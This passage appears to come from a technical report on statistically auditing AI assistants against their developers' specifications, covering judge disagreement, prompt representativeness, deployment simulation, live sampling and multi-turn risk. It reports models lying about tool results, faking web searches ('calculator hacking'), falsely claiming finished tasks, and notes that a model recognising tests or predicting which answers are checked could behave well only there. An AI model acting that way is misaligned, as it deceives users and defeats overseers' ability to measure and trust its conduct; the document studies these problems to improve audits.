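No judge was consistently strict or lenient, so an auditor can't fix the problem by shifting one judge's flag rate up or down. The results also depend heavily on how the auditor combines the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% when a flag required two of the three judges, and on 49.4% when it required only one.

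These requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement on everyday prompts is probably higher. The judges also date from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often. But higher agreement wouldn't prove that the specification is clear, because judges trained on similar data may interpret an unclear rule the same way.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 118 statements, one at a time, from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It generated 20 prompts for each statement and collected answers to all 2,360 from 16 models. Its main measure is how often a developer's model follows the developer's own rules when the same model is the judge. The averages were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

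Under one of OpenAI's rules, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also give disclaimers and generic advice that doesn't detail what the advice is for. Most models scored badly on this rule. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that answers had failed for trying to prevent harm too directly. In one case, the judges marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, which the judges followed at the expense of its purpose. By contrast, the rule that refusals should be about a sentence long and never preachy was easy to evaluate.

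An audit can therefore give a reliable violation rate for one rule in a specification and a nearly meaningless one for another. An average over all rules mixes the two. Part of the 18-point gap between Anthropic and Google may reflect how the companies write rules rather than how well their models follow them.

### Human labels that hide the problem

Human labels don't resolve the ambiguity in a rule if the labelling form allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one label. Most rating tasks require the rater to choose a single label even in these cases.

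Two answers in the political audit could receive the same recorded labels for different reasons. For the first, 30% of raters are sure that it breaks the rule and 70% are sure that it complies. For the second, every rater finds both labels reasonable, and 30% happen to choose "violation". If raters could instead tick every label they find reasonable, 30% would tick "violation" for the first answer and 100% would for the second.

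Rules that admit more than one reading can mislead an auditor who selects a judge by its agreement with people. A language model that finds both labels reasonable may settle on "violation" where most people settle on "compliant". It then appears to be wrong, even though every rater accepts its label. A judge that makes real mistakes elsewhere but breaks ties as people do can score higher. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, standard validation selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with ratings that allow several labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34% from one toxicity dataset and five models. Both figures describe the worst case, so the usual loss is presumably smaller.

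The earlier version also separates three reasons why recorded labels vary: raters interpret the item differently, their attention lapses, or they have to pick one of several labels they find reasonable. Forced-choice labels mix all three. Allowing several labels removes the third reason, and asking the same raters again would help identify lapses, which shouldn't recur consistently.

Methods that correct a judge with human labels have the same weakness, because on disputed answers they move the estimate towards the labels raters give when they have to choose. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about prediction-powered inference. The resulting interval is valid for the rate at which such raters would pick "violation", which may not be the rate at which the model breaks the rule under any reading its author intended.

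### Rulings and worked examples

An auditor can't discover the intended reading of a rule by querying the model or by collecting verdicts from a judge that hasn't been told it. The obvious source is whoever wrote the rule. If the developer specifies, for example, that advocacy on request doesn't count as arguing for one side, the violation rate has a definite meaning again and the usual confidence intervals apply.

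Finding out which reading the developer intends may take only a few rulings. Suppose the auditor has written out 16 possible readings, and the developer consistently follows one of them. Each time the developer rules on an answer that is acceptable under some of the remaining readings but not others, at least one reading is eliminated. Fifteen rulings are always enough, and four are enough if each eliminates half of the remaining readings. In practice, the developer's view may match none of the 16 or may change from case to case, and vague terms will keep producing new borderline answers.

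The larger problem is that the auditor relies on the developer to interpret the rule, and the developer benefits from a lenient reading. The developer should therefore choose a reading before anyone has counted violations under the alternatives. An auditor could instead ask a regulator or an independent panel to choose, but the audit would then measure compliance with that body's reading, and the developer may object that it never promised to follow that reading.

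A ruling also has no effect unless the judge follows it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took health conversations, each with a grading criterion, and had a language model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should then have reversed its verdict on every answer. It did so for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, despite a manual check, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small model that no auditor would now choose. Still, the test is easy to run and worth copying. Before relying on a ruling, the auditor can give the judge both versions of the rule and see whether its verdicts change on the disputed answers.

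Another repair is to add worked examples to the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues recommend including more of them, and suggest using disagreements between judges to find where they are needed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related procedure in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy to the same case and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who wrote the policy. This should find many unclear cases, but it will miss those on which the judge gives the same verdict under every wording. The paraphrase in Anahtarci's audit shows that this can happen.

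Examples settle the cases they describe and those that everyone considers similar. In one example in OpenAI's specification, the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. But all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues regard the two requests as directly analogous and the refusals as violations. One could reply that a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely truthful, while the essay would have to mislead its readers. The example doesn't settle whether the requests are analogous. Ahmed and colleagues also gave their judges examples of compliant and non-compliant answers, and the judges still marked the CPR instructions as non-compliant.

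### Reporting a rate for each reading

If nobody with authority will choose a reading, the auditor can report all the plausible ones. For the political rule, the earlier interval of 1.2% to 3.1% applies to the lenient reading, and the 100 flags under the strict one give 8.2% to 12.0%. Several claims can then be decided without deciding what the rule means:

| Developer's claim about the violation rate | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
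|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| At most 5% | Supported | Contradicted |
| At most 15% | Supported | Supported |

Only the claim that the rate is at most 5% depends on the reading. The auditor can also state with 95% confidence that both rates lie between 1.2% and 12.0%, because each end of that range fails at most 2.5% of the time.

More data narrows each interval but doesn't close the gap between them. With 100,000 answers, the lenient interval would run from 1.9% to 2.1% and the strict one from 9.8% to 10.2%. Practically all the remaining uncertainty would then be about the rule, and further queries would waste money. Even at 1,000 answers, the 8-point gap between the two readings is about four times the width of the lenient interval.

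Computing the range requires no extra queries if the auditor has kept the transcripts. If the judge makes mistakes, the auditor needs human labels under each reading to correct them, although one person can label an answer under several readings at once. If the readings can be ordered from lenient to strict, the auditor needs only the most lenient and the strictest to find the range. Otherwise, the number of readings to check grows quickly with the number of unclear terms. A rule with five such terms, each with two meanings, has 32 readings.

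Letting raters choose more than one label produces a similar range without anyone having to write the readings out. Suppose raters consider 2% of answers to be violations only, find both labels reasonable for 8%, and consider the rest compliant only. The violation rate is then between 2% and 10%, depending on how many of the disputed answers count as violations. Raters won't all choose the same labels, so the auditor also needs a cutoff for the share of raters who must accept "violation" before an answer counts as one. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. The creators of the toxicity dataset in their earlier experiment set it at 50%. An auditor can report results for more than one cutoff.

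The range depends on which readings the auditor includes. Leaving out a reasonable one makes the range too narrow, and adding a far-fetched one can make any model look potentially terrible. For a follow-up study, Anahtarci proposes collecting at least five readings from annotators or policy documents, without reference to any model's output, and fixing them before sending the first prompt. The same procedure would suit an audit. It stops the auditor from choosing readings to get a particular result, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

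### The value choice in a ruling

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of getting judges to agree on one reading. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about what a rule requires, choosing a reading is a moral or political decision. A language model that makes this decision silently and returns only a verdict presents its own values as if they followed from the text. They call this "normative smuggling". One of their examples is close to the political rule in this audit. OpenAI has described a judge model that scores ChatGPT's answers for political bias, using a rubric with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Political traditions disagree about what is legitimate or appropriate, so the judge has to apply one tradition's reading to produce a score.

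They also criticise the proposal to refine rules until judge models stop disagreeing. They think disagreement can mean that several positions are defensible. Perfect agreement might then be worse, because it would suggest that only one reading was ever correct.

But a developer or regulator who announces a ruling makes the choice openly. The ruling has a known author and can come with reasons, so critics can dispute it and the author can change it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that people can contest or appeal an institution's decisions but usually can't do so with a language model's verdict. They also accept that a model often has to settle on one interpretation to be useful. Their objection is therefore strong against an audit that gives a judge a vague rule and reports one percentage, but much weaker against one that states which reading it used and who chose it.

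A published ruling can still be a bad one. A developer could openly adopt the lenient reading and advertise a violation rate of 2%, and few readers would look up the ruling. An auditor can print the 10% rate from the strict reading next to the 2%, which shows how much of the low rate comes from the choice of reading.

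## How well audit prompts represent real use

Even if everyone agrees on how to read the rule and the judge applies it perfectly, the auditor's interval is only for the violation rate on the audit distribution. If people ask the assistant about politics differently from the auditor, the violation rate in real use could be far from 2%, and more audit prompts won't reveal the difference.

### How far the rate can move

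Call the audit distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Assume that the model responds to a given prompt in the same way whoever sends it, so that each prompt x has a single per-prompt violation probability p(x). (A model that recognises tests breaks this assumption.) The violation rate is the average of p(x), taken over P in the audit and over Q in deployment, and the two averages satisfy

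|p_audit − p_deployment| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. To see why, pick a threshold t between 0 and 1. The prompts with p(x) above t form an event, so P and Q give it probabilities that differ by at most TV(P, Q). The average of p(x) equals the average of these probabilities over all thresholds, so it can't differ by more than that either.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the smallest bound on the difference between the two rates that holds for every model. The difference equals this distance if a model always breaks the rule on prompts that are more probable under Q than under P, and never on any others.

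Suppose 90% of users' political prompts follow the audit distribution, and the other 10% are of a kind the auditor never sent, such as requests to polish a campaign leaflet. The distance between the audit distribution and real use is then 0.1. Given the auditor's interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, the violation rate in real use could be between 1.1% and 12.8%. Sending more prompts from the audit distribution would narrow the auditor's interval, but the ten percentage points of uncertainty about the untested prompts would remain.

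The auditor usually can't measure this distance because they have no sample from the deployment distribution. Even with a sample, the distance would be as hard to estimate for prompts as it is for free-text answers. It may also be close to 1. If an auditor draws from a list of 1,000 written prompts, those exact strings make up 100% of the audit distribution, but users almost never type them. The bound then allows almost any violation rate.

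An auditor can get a more useful bound by sorting prompts into kinds and assuming that each kind has the same violation rate in the audit as in deployment. The overall rates can then differ only if the mix of kinds differs. They differ by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest rates among the kinds.

Suppose all 20 flags in the political audit came from 200 emotionally charged prompts and none from the 800 calmer ones, so the estimated rates are 10% and 0%. The estimate for real use is then 5% if half of users' political prompts are charged, but only 0.1% if 1% are. This reweighting requires no new queries, but it requires the real shares of each kind of prompt, which the developer knows and the auditor doesn't. It also assumes that the rate for each kind is the same in real use as in the audit, which could be wrong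 because an auditor's charged prompts may be harsher than a typical user's.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a real case of the same effect. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had a language model score the answers for bias. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

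The 0.01% is also a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. An auditor therefore has to say whether a rate applies to all use or only to political use.

### A bias relative to its users

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) propose that a chatbot's political bias doesn't exist independently of a population of users. Their argument grew out of a dispute over a paper reporting that ChatGPT mostly agreed with Democrats. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), they asked ChatGPT the paper's 62 questions directly. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. When they made it pick a multiple-choice option, it answered about 80% directly. People don't normally talk to chatbots in multiple-choice format, so the second result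 is poor evidence about what users see.

A violation rate is defined for a stated distribution of prompts, so it can depend on which population of users those prompts represent. OpenAI's tests also suggest that the choice of population matters. Charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did, so the same model could show more bias to some groups of users than to others.

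Some audit claims don't require prompts that represent real use. The probability that the assistant breaks the rule on one fixed question doesn't depend on who else uses the assistant. An auditor can also publish a list of questions and report the violation rate on that list, as long as nobody mistakes it for the rate in real use.

Real populations of users send very different prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used MAUVE to compare sets of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. MAUVE measures the overlap between two collections of text and approaches 0 as they become more different. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05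 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, although all the prompts were in English.

An auditor can't use MAUVE in the bound above because it compares embeddings and is not a total variation distance. A low score also doesn't show that violation rates differ, because the prompts may differ only in ways irrelevant to the rule. The auditor has to measure violations on both sets of prompts to find out how much the change in prompts matters.

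### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI did this in June 2026, with a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has four main steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
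2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a judge label each response for every kind of misbehaviour on a list. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the results of tools, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The method replays only one response per conversation, so it doesn't capture how users would have reacted to the new model.

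For GPT-5.4, they recorded their forecasts and statistical tests publicly before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had inspected the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind to the results, although OpenAI couldn't have used it to decide whether to release the model. These are some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses:

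| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases that OpenAI examined in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The first two forecasts were excellent, and the last three were worse than assuming that nothing would change.

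Deployment simulation did well at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the existing test for 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed the test, so it couldn't predict a change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the existing test for 16.

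The results did not support the first preregistered hypothesis, that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Deployment simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is of limited help in deciding whether to trust a forecast, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much.

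Their second hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat estimates from the existing test. The final analysis favoured deployment simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, and say this result should not count as confirmatory. The corrections made the comparison harder for their own method. For the forecasts made before the release, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

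The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They traced the errors to two sources, an unrealistic test environment and the prompts. To measure the effect of the environment, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again and compared the new flag rate with the original one. The model and the prompts were the same, so a systematic difference had to come from the environment, which includes the software that generates the answers and tools such as web search. To measure the effect of the prompts, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own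 deployment and from GPT-5.2's in the same environment.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and the real product's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is fairly reassuring about prompts, because the total variation bound allows far larger errors. At a violation rate of 10 per 100,000, a distance of only 0.001 would allow the rate to rise elevenfold. But the result comes from consecutive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which could attract different uses.

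Tools are harder to replay than text, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model could do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about chance.

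### Replaying public conversations

An outside auditor can't replay OpenAI's private conversations but can replay WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well this works. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final responses, and had GPT-5 Thinking label the responses in 19 categories. They then compared the flag rates with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

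For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat rates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000. If the same margin applied to the political rule, a measured rate of 2% would be compatible with 0.2% or 22% in real use. Estimates this rough can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a developer keeps to a limit of 5%. The margin summarises past errors for one company's models and is not a confidence interval, so the errors for another model or rule could be larger.

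In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's recent private conversations gave somewhat better forecasts than WildChat's older public ones, with an average error of a factor of 1.75 rather than 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Old prompts can also reveal new problems. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and it occurred about as often on WildChat prompts as in real deployment.

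WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools. These categories include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and their reported errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That ratio must use a different kind of average from Sheahan and Carroll's other figures, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat's weakness here is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few involved tools.

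The judge in these tests could read the model's reasoning before its answer, which developers generally don't show to outsiders. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model had doubts. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered fewer models, the error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor of the political rule should lose little by not seeing the reasoning, because the rule concerns what the assistant tells the user.

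OpenAI supplied the models, the judge and the real rates for all these comparisons, and nobody outside the company can check the real rates. The same judge labelled both sets of responses, so the comparisons measure how well one flag rate predicts another and would not reveal a mistake the judge makes equally often on both. The researchers also ran the models with the real product's safety systems, so an outsider who uses the developer interface may be testing something slightly different.

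It is also unclear how well the results carry over to other companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, and their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial conversations. This suggests that WildChat can help compare models, but two methods can agree on a ranking and both be wrong about the rates in real use. Developers can also train on a public set of prompts, and their models may then behave better on those prompts than on others.

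### Checking live answers at random

An auditor who can sample at random from the answers users received doesn't have to guess what users will ask. Random sampling makes the audit distribution the same as the deployment distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Suppose the assistant gives 10 million political answers in a month. If the auditor picks 1,000 of them at random and the judge finds 20 violations, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that between 1.2% and 3.1% of that month's political answers broke the rule.

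This guarantee needs very few assumptions because all of the randomness comes from the auditor's selection. The checked answers only have to be a random sample of the delivered ones. The interval is valid for the month's average even if users copy prompts from each other, an election changes what they ask, or the developer updates the model halfway through the month. It is also valid regardless of the developer's training data, although a model will probably behave better if its training resembled real use.

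The auditor must select answers unpredictably, because a model that could tell which ones the auditor will check could behave well on only those. The auditor should therefore choose after the model has answered, using random numbers from outside the developer's systems. The auditor must also be able to judge the selected answers. For a rule against false statements, it may be easier to have the model justify an answer and then check the justification. This works only if people rarely accept justifications for wrong answers, so a version of the earlier problem of mistaken judges remains.

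Random checks support claims about averages, but they don't rule out rare disasters. Suppose each answer a model gives has a 1 in 10 million chance of being catastrophic. An auditor who checks a million answers has a 90% chance of finding no catastrophic ones, yet the chance of at least one in the next 10 million answers is 63%. Users will also have read the answers before the auditor checks them, unless the developer delays delivery. A claim about next month also requires assuming that neither the model nor its use will change much.

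### What access this requires

A black-box audit can't include random checks of live answers, because those checks require access to other people's conversations. The developer would have to provide a complete list of answers from the audit period, let the auditor draw from it, and disclose the selected conversations with enough context to judge them. If only one answer in a thousand is political, someone has to screen about a million answers to find 1,000 political ones, and the audit will miss any violations that the screening misses.

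Even a developer may not have permission to sample every conversation. Williams and colleagues excluded users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If such exclusions covered a fifth of all answers and the violation rate in the rest were 2%, the overall rate could be from 1.6% to 21.6%.

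Privacy is the obvious objection to giving an auditor real conversations. The developer could instead run the auditor's judge on the selected answers and report only the number of flags, but then the auditor has to trust the developer to run the judge properly.

The developer could also leave damaging conversations off the list. To make this harder, the auditor can hold some conversations through ordinary accounts and check that they appear. If the developer had dropped 3% of conversations at random, an auditor who held 100 would have only about a 5% chance of finding them all on the list. A developer who dropped only violations would be harder to catch, because the auditor's own conversations would have to include violations.

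*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, discusses direct sharing of usage data and two less demanding options, transparency reports and donations of data by users. A transparency report could give the share of each kind of prompt, which an auditor needs for reweighting. Donations don't require the developer's cooperation, because an auditor could recruit volunteers, collect their conversations and judge the answers they received. The result would describe the volunteers, who may differ from other users. For example, people who ask a chatbot for propaganda are probably less likely than most to volunteer. The auditor should also treat each volunteer as one draw, however many conversations they donate, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

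## Conversations, adaptive users and adaptive auditors

The statistics so far mostly treat one answer to one prompt as one draw. In a conversation, each answer depends on the earlier ones because they are part of the model's input, so one violation can make another more likely. Auditors add a second kind of dependence when they choose the next prompt, or decide to stop, based on the verdicts so far. Users add a third when they learn which requests work and send more of them.

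### Counting conversations

An auditor can handle dependence between turns by counting each conversation as one draw, as Chaudhary and colleagues did in their certificates. If 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a violation, the exact interval for the share of such conversations is again 1.2% to 3.1%. However, if each conversation has 20 turns, the auditor needs 20,000 answers to get 1,000 draws.

Treating those 20,000 answers as independent would overstate the precision. Suppose each of the 20 bad conversations contains ten violations, so that 1% of all answers break the rule. The formula for independent draws gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The correct calculation treats each conversation's share of violations as one observation and gives 0.22 points, about three times as much.

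The auditor also needs a way to simulate the user. A fixed script is easy to use, but its later messages don't depend on the audited model's answers. A language model playing the user can respond to those answers, but the audit's result then applies to conversations with that simulated user.

Could the auditor avoid this expense by testing single answers and multiplying? Suppose each turn has a 1% risk of a violation and a conversation has 20 turns. How many conversations are sure to be free of violations depends on what the 1% describes:

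| The 1% risk holds for | Conversations guaranteed free of violations |
|---|---|
| Every turn, after any possible history without a violation | 82% |
| Every turn, averaged over the histories that really occur | 80% |
| Opening messages only | 0% |

The 82% is 0.99^20, which is also the exact figure if turns are independent. The 80% holds however the turns depend on each other, because a conversation contains 20 × 1% = 0.2 violations on average, and the share of conversations with at least one violation can't exceed that average. In the worst case, no conversation has more than one violation and exactly 80% are clean. If all the violations fall in the same conversations, 99% are clean. Dependence therefore lowers the share of clean conversations by at most two percentage points here, provided that the auditor measured each turn's risk on real histories.

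Measuring the risk on opening messages is a much worse mistake. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training score computed on single prompts can't by itself bound the risk over a conversation. Two models can have the same score while one never fails in conversation and the other fails at every turn. The same argument applies to an audit of opening messages. The paper also shows that safety on single prompts carries over to conversations if, roughly, the risky moments in a conversation have single-prompt counterparts with the same intent and a similar risk. Checking this requires the model's token probabilities, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

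In practice, risk does change with conversation depth. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who persisted with harmful requests, and found that safe responses became less common from about the third or fourth turn. The lowest rate of safe responses was 15%, for Gemma-4-26B-A4B in the longest conversations. The effect also occurs with ordinary users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on real WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did.

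An auditor who can't run long conversations could model the dependence between turns instead. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used a Markov chain, which assumes that the chance that the next answer is right depends only on the current state. Its prediction of accuracy at turn ten was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those are good predictions for mathematics questions, but an error of nearly four points would be larger than a violation rate of 2%.

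### Certificates for many turns

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify a model's safety in conversations where the user reacts to every answer. It starts from the first row of the table. If the model stays safe with probability at least p at each turn, from any safe state and against any permitted message, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20, and it stays above 90% for only two turns.

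Liu and colleagues prove that this decline is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a system with no memory that is safe with probability p at each turn stays safe for k turns with probability exactly pᵏ. They then add two assumptions. The first is that conversations fall into a few clusters, which lets the certificate separately bound the risk within each cluster and the risk of moving between clusters. This can help when the riskiest states are hard to reach or hard to stay in. The second, "safety persistence", is that each turn has probability at least β of both being safe and preserving most of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. The guarantee is then βᵏ.

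The second assumption can't produce the improvement that Liu and colleagues claim for it. Turns that are safe and keep their distance are a subset of safe turns, so β can't exceed p if both are exact. They estimate β at 0.79 and p at 0.78 for Llama 2 7B, and the difference must come from how they estimated the two numbers.

These are some of their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Llama 2 7B. The last column is the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe under an attack that adapts to the model's answers:

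| Model | Turns | Bound from pᵏ | Full certificate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Observed safety was above the certified bound in every test, but bounds this low are easy to exceed. The certificates cover only users whose messages differ from a reference message by at most five characters, so they exclude anyone who writes a different sentence. They also depend on estimates from 100 samples per cluster, and on clusters found in harmless conversations.

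Simply sampling conversations seems more useful to an auditor. For GPT-4o over five turns, 78 safe conversations out of 100 give an exact interval of 69% to 86% for the probability that a conversation is safe, with no assumption about clusters or distances. The interval applies only to the attack that produced those conversations, but that is at least an attack someone might carry out.

### Violations spread over several answers

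A conversation can break some rules even if no single answer in it does, so adding up risks over turns can understate the risk for the whole conversation. For example, a user might ask the assistant about ten policies in turn, and each answer might give a fair account but include one extra drawback for the same party's position. A judge could pass all ten answers when reading them separately, yet reasonably call the full transcript one-sided. The violation rate per answer would then be zero, while the rate per conversation could be anything up to 100%.

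*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines conversational risk accumulation by three conditions: the session as a whole violates the policy, every turn scores below the alarm threshold when scored alone, and a score that uses the history crosses its own threshold. One of the paper's categories is a series of disclosures about a person that are each harmless but together identify them. OpenAI has described a similar difficulty with conversations about self-harm, where it says signals of risk can be spread across otherwise ordinary messages.

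Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 eight-turn sessions that pairs harmful sessions with harmless ones on the same topic. Equal length matters because in an older dataset, every harmful session had three user turns and every harmless one had one, so a detector could get a perfect score by counting turns.

Mishra and colleagues measured detectors by the probability that a random harmful session gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, reached about 1.0 on the artificial sessions but only 0.695 on a set with attacks written by people. Their own detector, trained only on artificial sessions, reached 0.919 on the human set, and another open classifier, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.997. So a judge that reads whole transcripts can catch this kind of violation, but its accuracy on artificial conversations is poor evidence of its accuracy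 on real ones. These results don't show how common such violations are in real use.

The auditor can repair this by having the judge label the transcript as well as each answer. The statistics don't change, since each conversation still gets one verdict. Human labels become more expensive, because people have to read 20 answers to check one verdict.

### Stopping early and choosing the next prompt

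A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test is true. An auditor who rejects a developer's claim whenever p is below 0.05 wrongly rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time, as long as the sample size was fixed in advance. An auditor who computes p after every batch and stops once it dips below 0.05 has several chances to reject a true claim, and with five equal batches the probability of doing so rises to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to make a false rejection eventually.

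Choosing prompts based on earlier answers causes a different problem. If an auditor notices a violation about rent control and then sends 30 more prompts about housing, the prompts are no longer a sample from any stated distribution, and the share of answers flagged mostly reflects which topics the auditor chose.

The auditor can still recover the average by picking prompts at random with known probabilities, even if those probabilities depend on the past in arbitrary ways. If a prompt was twice as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, its verdict counts half as much. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this weighting on a fixed pool of prompts, along with a cheaper model's guesses for the prompts not yet labelled. Its intervals remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled samples than other methods.

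The method saves labels but not queries, because it first runs the audited model on the whole pool. The size of the pool also limits precision, because *CELEUS* adds Hoeffding's margin for that size to extend the result from the pool to the distribution it came from. With 1,000 prompts and half of a 5% error allowance spent on this step, the margin is 4.7 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful when the violation rate is 2%.

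### Betting against the claim

An auditor who wants complete freedom to choose what to test and when to stop can replace the p-value with an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is the running total of those winnings.

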